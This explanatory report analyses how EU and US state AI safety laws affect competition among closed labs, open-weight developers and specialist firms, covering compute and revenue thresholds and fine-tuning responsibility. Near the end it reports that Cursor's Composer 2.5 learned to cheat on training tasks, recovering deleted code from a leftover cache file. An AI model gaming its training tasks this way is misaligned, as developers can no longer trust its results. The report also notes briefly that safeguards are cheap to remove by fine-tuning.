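# Open-weight and closed AI models under safety regulation: effects on competition

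## Open-weight models, base models and the firms that use them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers controlled by its developer or the developer's partners, and everyone else uses it through a website, app or programming interface. The European Union, through its AI Act, and some US states have begun to regulate the safety of both. These rules typically require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, document the models and guard them against misuse. Because the firms under these rules compete for many of the same customers, a safety rule can also shift costs and sales from one firm to another.

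### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights are the numbers inside the function. There are billions of them, and trillions in the largest models.

Pretraining starts from random weights. The developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability *p* to the actual next token, and training software adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log *p*. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer.

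Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate it at six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators often use training compute to decide which models a rule covers.

Pretraining produces a base model, which reliably does nothing except continue text. A user who types a question may get an answer or four more questions, as if the first had come from an exam paper. The model already has most of the finished product's knowledge, but it does not consistently follow or refuse instructions. People sometimes call such a model "unaligned". Here the word means only that the model has not yet had alignment training, and does not imply hostile behaviour.

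In the next stage, alignment training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then have it produce its own, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is how the model learns to converse, refuse some requests and follow the developer's rules. Developers now also train for skill in this stage, for instance by rewarding code that passes automatic tests, so a company that goes back to a base model loses some of that skill as well as the refusals. Some specialists still want base models.

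Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. A hospital supplier, for example, might fine-tune a model on clinical notes. The firm can change all the weights or, more cheaply, leave them unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. Fine-tuning the same 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain it. Small companies can enter this part of the market only because fine-tuning costs so much less than pretraining. For the same reason, it is also cheap to strip a model of its safeguards.

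### What a developer publishes, and what it keeps

Developers release a model's weights by posting the files online, usually on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for models. They normally include code for running the model, a short technical description and a licence. Some developers publish both the base model and the aligned version, while others publish only the aligned version.

Developers almost never release the training data with an open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the accepted definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which already maintained the definition for software, also maintains this one and sums it up in *ATO 2026* (2026) as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. Mozilla does describe a full release, in which a Swiss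 public consortium published weights, data and training code together. Most "open" models include less than this and are more accurately called "open-weight".

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that without a model's training data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild it from scratch or check how its developer made it. They can still repurpose it with the weights alone, which is what matters to a regulator concerned with misuse. Licences do little to prevent such misuse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers attach their own conditions to open models, as Meta did with Llama 2, and that some of these conditions are incompatible with open source. But developers can enforce the conditions only against users they can find and sue. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although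 the licence forbade it.

When a developer offers a model as a service, the customer sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, but never holds the model. The developer can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts, replace the model overnight or retire it. According to CSET, the developer also decides whether customers may fine-tune a closed model, and oversees any fine-tuning it allows. Özcan and colleagues write that published weights come with "no undo button", since the developer cannot recall them.

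### Three kinds of firm

Incumbent labs are the established developers of the leading closed models, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sell subscriptions to people and charge businesses by the token. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026 above $65 billion. Nobody else can offer a lab's model without its consent, so the lab sets the price. According to Mozilla, closed providers by default include assurances such as security certifications, compliance with US health-privacy law and promises not to retain data, which open providers mostly do not.

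Open-weight developers give their models away, so anyone with servers can offer them to paying customers, as specialised hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks do. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an advocacy brief from October 2026, argues that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing alone. The developer that paid for the training then collects little from other companies' sales of its model and has to earn its money from its own hosting, cloud services or chips.

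Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and office automation, on 1 December 2026. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can download the weights free of charge or use the model through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, where a faster version runs on chips Amazon designed. Nvidia and AMD also tune many of their open models to their own processors, and each put more than 200 new model repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a loop for Chinese labs in which low prices and free weights attract users, their use improves the models, and the better models attract more users. A developer that gives away its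 weights can still raise prices on its own service. DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla.

Specialist firms adapt someone else's model to one field or product and sell the result, such as a coding assistant, a tool for reading contracts or a customer-service system. They earn income from subscriptions and contracts, and they contribute data, knowledge of the field and the work of fitting a model into a customer's systems. Some build on a closed model through the lab's interface, which leaves the lab able to raise the price or change the model they depend on. With open weights, the firm holds its own copy and can keep it unchanged for years. Amazon (2026) said its customers want weights so that they can run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. The drawback is that the specialist relies on a pretraining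 run it knows very little about.

Control after release differs among the three roughly as follows.

| After release, can the firm … | Incumbent lab (closed model) | Open-weight developer | Specialist firm (on open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| see how people use the model? | Yes, unless it has promised not to keep data | Only on its own service | Among its own customers, if it hosts the product |
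| cut off a user? | Yes | Only on its own service | Yes, if it hosts the product |
| correct the model? | Yes, for everyone at once | It can publish a new version, but old copies remain | Yes, in its own product |
| withdraw the model? | Yes | No | Its own version, if it has not published it |
| say what went into pretraining? | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

One company can have several roles in this market. Google and OpenAI sell closed models and also publish smaller open-weight ones (Gemma and gpt-oss, respectively). Amazon sells other firms' models alongside its own. A specialist that publishes its fine-tuned weights also becomes an open-weight developer, and loses the same control over them as other such developers do.

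### The market at the end of 2026

The gap between open and closed models matters for regulation because a rule that burdens one kind affects sales more when customers can easily switch to the other. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, had 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best US open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

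The lag between open-weight and closed models shrinks when a strong open-weight model is released, then grows until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. The lag at release has not narrowed steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. The true lag may be longer, since labs keep some models to themselves.

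Other measurements of the gap between open and closed models are similar. Mozilla put it at about four months in September. Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), put it at two to five months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, 2026). These figures replace an older estimate that open models performed about 15 percent worse, which came from *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel.

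However, the lag varies considerably by field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer-than-average lag in cybersecurity, one of the fields that worry regulators most. The gap is wider still in science. Amazon tested models on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 67.9 percent of them, compared with 35.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 21.3 percent for Ergo.

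Amazon's other results suggest that public tests overstate how well open models perform relative to closed ones. On DeepSWE, a public software engineering test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Amazon's Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon wrote the second test and had a product to launch, so Ergo's lead over Kimi deserves some suspicion, but the company had no obvious reason to make Ergo trail Opus by twenty points. For a buyer with unusual tasks, "three months behind" probably understates the gap.

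Open models can be cheaper to use, however. According to 凤凰网's report on the Hugging Face study, the open model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, solved 69 percent of tasks in the DeepSWE runs at an average of $3.99 each. The closed model Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent at $13.41.

OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to models from dozens of labs. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a year of this traffic. Open-weight models handled 31 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of customers' spending. These shares imply that a token from a closed model brought in roughly ten times as much money as one from an open model.

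OpenRouter's customers can change models with a line of code, and many run software agents that use large numbers of tokens, so they are likely to be more sensitive to price than the market as a whole. The platform also handles only part of that market. It processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, while Fireworks alone was already handling more than 40 trillion a day, or 280 trillion a week, in August, according to figures that Cloutier and colleagues quote.

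In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. When asked about obstacles, 26 percent of developers named security, privacy or compliance, about as many as named the cost of computing. Yet developers who had abandoned open models did not name compliance noticeably more often than those who stayed. Mozilla attributes their leaving to the daily work of running the models. The survey is weak evidence on regulation, since it groups compliance with security and does not single out AI safety law, but it suggests that other burdens have so far mattered more to users of open models.

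Chinese developers lead in open models by nearly every measure. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times by March 2026, compared with 723 million times for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. For specialist firms, the models people build on are more telling than downloads. By February 2026, 70 percent of new fine-tunes and other adaptations started from Chinese models and 4 percent from European ones, whose share had peaked at 58 percent. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released from January to July 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models.

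Chinese models also lead in usage. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and they accounted for 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Lambert and Brand note that automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people from it counts once. Among models of known size, those under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of Hugging Face downloads and those above 100 billion for only 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻. Downloads are therefore weak evidence of who leads in the very large models that most safety rules target. Raschka's scores are better evidence, and a Chinese model ranks first there too. How Washington should respond became a separate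 dispute in 2026.

More American firms are releasing open-weight models again. Besides Amazon and Nvidia, they include Meta, whose Muse-Glimmer-30B has a permissive licence, and the younger companies Thinking Machines and Reflection. 凤凰网 lists models from all of these firms except Amazon among the autumn's notable releases. Europe has one major developer of open-weight models, Mistral of France. Its Mistral Large 4 scored 39.4 on Amazon's private tasks, well behind Ergo and Kimi, so the European Union is writing rules for a market in which its main developer is not among the leaders.

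### One rule, three bills

Suppose a law requires the developer of a model to test it for dangerous abilities before release and to act against misuse afterwards, and the tests cost $5 million. For a lab with $65 billion in revenue, that is less than 0.01% of revenue, and the lab can meet the second duty with its existing logs and account controls. An open-weight developer pays the same $5 million, cannot recover it from the hosts that sell its model, and can act against misuse only on its own service. A specialist firm with $20 million in sales would spend a quarter of its annual revenue on the tests if the law treats it as a developer. If the law does not, or if the firm may rely on the original developer's tests, its costs could be close to zero, and the rule might even favour it.

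The sums are invented, but real firms are in all three positions, and the duty is worded the same way for each. How much does the burden of actual rules differ between these firms, and is the difference large enough to keep new firms out of the market?

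## Which developers the rules cover

Each safety law for AI models imposes duties only on developers above a coverage threshold, which is an amount of training compute, revenue or spending. A firm just above the threshold may have to compete with firms just below it that don't have the cost of complying, so the level of the threshold can affect competition as much as the duties do.

### The laws and their thresholds

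California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, sets two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

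Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. For a firm below the revenue threshold, the report needs to include only a website, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A model card, the description that developers usually publish anyway, is enough if it includes these items.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, respond to the risks they find, and use outside evaluators. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human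 supervision, or escaping control.

New York began with different thresholds. Under the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as first signed in December 2025, a developer counted as large once it had spent a total of more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The Act also covered distillation, in which a firm trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced these tests with California's two thresholds (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its history). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, exempts colleges in the state when they do academic research.

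Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law with the same two thresholds (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, notes that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit, and thinks the three states coordinated their laws.

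The European Union's AI Act covers many more models. It applies to general-purpose models that a developer offers in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties.

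| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | All: transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days. Large: safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same two lines | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a filing every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation, for large developers only | From 1 January 2027 |
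| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same two lines | As in New York, but with a yearly filing. Large: also a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training data | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
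| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity and notice to the Commission | Same | Same |

The EU and the three states penalise small firms very differently. The EU could in theory fine a start-up €15 million even if its annual turnover were only €20 million, though the Commission would be unlikely to go that far because it has to keep fines proportionate. The three states could not impose their main penalties on the same start-up, but it would still have to publish a transparency report if it trained a frontier model. For a lab with $65 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is almost $2 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million.

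To address opponents' concerns, California legislators raised the draft law's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Illinois has since adopted a similar requirement that starts in 2028.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey compares the three states and defends this light approach. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Other states may copy the approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

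### The EU exemption for open-source models

The three state laws do not exempt open-weight models. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, so a developer that publishes weights must produce the same report as one that launches a paid service. Article 53 of the AI Act does contain an exemption, which depends on the licence, what the developer publishes and whether it charges money.

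The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use, limit the model to research or require very large users to obtain separate permission. Meta's Llama licences fail on the last point because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a licence. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It does not have to publish the training data or code, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

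A developer that qualifies for the exemption does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for firms that build on its model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Of all these duties, the summary may be the most uncomfortable for an open-weight developer that has never disclosed its data sources.

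Part of the saving comes at the expense of specialist firms. A company that builds on a closed model has a legal right to information about what the model can do and where it fails, but one that builds on an exempt open model does not. It has to rely on what the developer chose to publish and on its own tests, though it can at least run those tests on the weights themselves.

A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model or makes money from it in another way, such as by requiring users to buy support or hand over personal data. Under the guidelines, a developer also loses it by offering the weights free to academics while selling licences to businesses. A developer can still sell optional services alongside a free model. Amazon offers Ergo's weights free and sells a version on its cloud, which looks compatible with this rule, provided the licence is permissive enough.

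Systemic risk also ends the exemption. Once an open model passes 10²⁵ operations, its developer takes on the testing and security duties and must also produce all the documentation it was previously exempt from. A closed developer that passes the threshold already has the documentation, so the open developer takes on more new duties.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, deals mainly with the separate rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would not have changed the compute threshold or the open-source exemption.

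### Which open models reach the thresholds

The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, needs one adjustment for most recent open models. These use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Only these active parameters count towards the estimate:

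compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's systemic-risk line and a thirtieth of the American states' line. The same calculation for GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, and for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, uses the figures their developers published:

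| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of EU line (10²⁵) | Share of state line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% | 6.8% |

Of the three models, only Llama 3.1 exceeds the EU threshold, yet by 2026 it was the least capable. It does not use a mixture of experts, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters, which increases the compute needed for training. A developer that trains more efficiently can therefore build a better model and have fewer duties.

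These estimates cover only pretraining, but the EU and the states also count later training. GLM-5 would cross the EU threshold if its later training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half of what pretraining took. That much later training is plausible for some models, because developers now use a lot of compute to train models for reasoning and coding. Reaching the state threshold is implausible, because Z.ai would have had to use almost fourteen times as much compute for later training as for pretraining.

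Outsiders can check part of this calculation for an open model, because the published files show how many parameters are active, but they have to trust the developer on the number of tokens. For a closed model, they usually know neither figure.

### Do the thresholds catch the right firms?

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report puts the cost of renting chips for the model's training at $5.6 million. At the same cost per operation, reaching the EU line of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million, and reaching the state line of 10²⁶ would cost about $170 million. These are rough figures that leave out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, so a new firm would need considerably more. Even so, a venture-backed company could reach the EU line with one good funding round, while only the best-funded start-ups could reach the state line.

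Both thresholds will cover more firms as compute gets cheaper. If the cost of an operation halved every two years, a training run that cost $170 million at the end of 2024 would cost about $43 million at the end of 2028. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) traces the 10²⁶ threshold to a 2023 executive order by President Biden, issued when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The article cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

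In that article, Michelle Lopes Maldonado concludes that fixed thresholds will become a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. That seems too strong for the American laws. The projection counts models, and one company may release a dozen. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to provide only a short report for each model, incident reports and some protections for employees. The argument is stronger in the EU, where the lower threshold applies regardless of revenue.

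A better-supported complaint is that the thresholds miss capable models. The Center for Data Innovation points out that developers can use distillation to copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one, and that reasoning models do much of their computing after training, when they answer questions. Ordinary pretraining can also produce capable models that the thresholds miss, as DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 show. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that critics of SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, had predicted this problem. New York's original rule on distilled models would have covered some of the missed models, but its $5 million threshold would also have covered quite small companies.

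Developers of capable models below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations have a competitive advantage. A closed lab above the threshold has to maintain a safety framework and, in Illinois from 2028, pay for audits. An open-weight developer whose model performs almost as well on a fraction of the compute has neither duty in any of the three states.

The EU has more room to correct such cases. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, which lets it cover a strong, efficient open model. A developer above that threshold can argue that its model should not count because it is weaker than the most advanced ones. This flexibility also makes it harder for a developer to predict whether the rules will cover its model.

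Maldonado wants Congress to go further and have a federal agency define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities, with regular updates. That definition would fit the purpose of the laws better than a count of operations, but a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. A small firm might have to pay for tests just to learn that it was exempt. With a compute threshold, it can tell whether it is exempt before training starts.

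### The dispute over 10²⁵

In October 2026 a public dispute broke out in Washington over where to set the threshold. Anthropic had drafted a federal safety bill that treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, a tenth of the level in the state laws. David Sacks, a venture investor and former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected on X. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes him as writing that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as drafted it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

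The cost figures partly support Sacks. A company can cross the threshold with $17 million in chip rental, so the rules would not cover only the richest labs, and each year more companies will be able to afford to cross it. The most exposed firms would be the younger American companies that train their own open-weight models, such as Reflection and Thinking Machines. GLM-5 reached two-thirds of the threshold in pretraining alone, so a start-up that wanted to match the leading Chinese open models would probably have to cross it.

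The claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend. Most AI companies there buy access to a large model or fine-tune someone else's, and fine-tuning takes far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The bill would cover them only if it also counted the compute used to train the original model. The number of start-ups affected would also depend on whether the bill had a second test, such as revenue, to separate them from the large labs.

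Supporters of compute thresholds say they protect small developers. California's legislature said in SB 53 that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In a 2024 paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is easy to measure and that developers know it early. Compute also rises with a model's abilities and cost, they said, so a high enough threshold exempts firms with few resources. They wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter and then test the models above the threshold more closely.

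On this view, a compute threshold protects small firms, and Sacks's complaint is that Anthropic's draft set it too low. But this protection weakens over time unless someone keeps raising the threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions, because the final bill dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust them.

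California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it, both of which favour keeping a simple numerical threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make. Raising the compute threshold would spare more small firms but leave more capable open models outside the law.

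### How revenue tests treat rich companies and start-ups

A revenue test makes the duties depend on who owns a model as well as on how much compute was used to train it. Suppose Amazon and a start-up each publish the weights of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The start-up has raised $2 billion from investors and has $50 million in annual sales. Both are frontier developers under the state laws, but only Amazon has enough revenue to count as a large one. Amazon needs a safety framework, risk summaries, regular filings and eventually an audit, while the start-up publishes a short report.

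Amazon would be a large developer even if it earned nothing from the model, because the laws count gross revenue from any business, including its online shop. Meta and Nvidia are in the same position. The start-up's $2 billion does not count because it is investment, not revenue. New York's original spending test would in effect have counted it, because the training run alone would have cost about $340 million at DeepSeek's cost per operation, well over the $100 million limit.

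The revenue test therefore favours well-funded start-ups over established companies that give their models away. If such a start-up's sales pass $500 million, the full set of duties applies from the following calendar year, although Illinois allows at least 90 days before the first audit requirement. If Amazon buys the start-up, Amazon's revenue counts as well, because the laws include any company that controls the developer. The revenue of a minority investor without control does not count.

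Neither model in the example is safer than the other, and the start-up may have fewer people to test its model before release. The revenue threshold reflects what a firm can afford, and California's legislature accepted the resulting risk. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

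## When fine-tuning makes a firm responsible for a model

A coverage threshold is simple to apply when one company trains a model from start to finish. Once a specialist firm modifies that model, a regulator also has to decide who is responsible for the result. Holding the original developer responsible for every later version gives it a reason not to publish its weights, while holding each modifier responsible for the whole model means a small firm has to document a pretraining run it took no part in. EU and California lawmakers have mostly tried to divide responsibility based on the amount of compute used.

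### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. According to a recital, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act does not specify when. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the compute that went into the original model as an indicator of such a change.

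The Commission chose a fraction because the same training text takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover firms that adapt large models but not firms that make the same change to small ones.

Sometimes the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, for instance because the developer never disclosed how much text it used. The Commission then applies a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it does not. Most models in each group took more than 10²⁵ or 10²³ operations respectively, so the fixed threshold is usually stricter than one based on the model's actual compute, and a modifier can become responsible after less fine-tuning because the developer did not disclose enough.

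A firm that modifies a model enough to become responsible for it has narrower duties than the original developer. Its technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative in the EU. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the firm must notify the Commission and meet all the testing and security requirements. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk.

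### How much training it takes to cross the line

Take DeepSeek-V3, with its 37 billion active parameters and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations of training. Suppose a specialist fine-tunes it on a billion tokens, roughly the text of ten thousand books:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The EU threshold for this model is a third of the original training compute, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The specialist's fine-tuning used about 1/5,000 of that. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, only the number of training tokens matters. The firm would cross the threshold only after training on about 4.9 trillion tokens, a third of the original 14.8 trillion.

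| Point reached | Modifier's compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | Chip rental at DeepSeek's cost per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist's fine-tune | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion | $380 |
| EU line if the original compute were unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 150 billion | $57,000 |
| EU line | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 trillion | $1.9 million |
| Original and added training together reach 10²⁵ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 30 trillion | $11 million |

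A well-funded start-up can afford $1.9 million, but a company fine-tuning a model on contracts or clinical notes will not have trillions of tokens of them. Lack of data therefore keeps most specialists below the threshold more reliably than lack of money does. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for existing data because the model generates its own attempts at a task, and the firm needs only a way to score them.

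How much of that compute counts is debatable. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and a firm could argue that generating the attempts does not qualify. When a firm checks whether its model has reached 10²⁵ operations, the count is broader and includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the firm throws away.

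That broader count also includes the compute used to train any weights a firm starts from, so two companies can together produce a systemic-risk model although neither used 10²⁵ operations. If the first used 9 × 10²⁴ and the second added 1.5 × 10²⁴, the total would exceed the threshold. But the second firm would have added only a sixth of the original compute, so the one-third test would not make it a provider.

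### A specialist well above the line

Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells a coding assistant, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning its origin. Users found references to Kimi, and the company confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that Moonshot's training used roughly a quarter of the compute that went into Composer 2, and Cursor's training used the rest.

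If so, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the EU line. Its next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights, and Cursor's share of the compute rose to 85 percent, according to *Model Drop* (2026). That puts Cursor's compute at about 17 times the line. Cursor would count as a provider of both models in the EU if it offers them there and its figures match the Commission's way of counting. Robinson was explaining why Composer's test results differed from Kimi's, so he may have counted operations that the Commission would leave out.

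Cursor could also owe the full systemic-risk duties for Composer 2, even though it built the model on another company's free download, and these duties might be a bigger burden than the documentation. Composer 2 took four times the compute of its base, Kimi K2.5, so it would have passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3 took more than that.

There is a good case for holding Cursor responsible. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model learned to cheat on some of its training tasks. Cursor had deleted parts of working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover deleted code. Moonshot could hardly have tested for behaviour that came from Cursor's own training tasks.

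The Commission expected few modifiers to meet its criterion in 2025 and more to do so later. Cursor's example suggests that the later ones will be firms that are becoming AI labs themselves. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute.

### Who answers below the line

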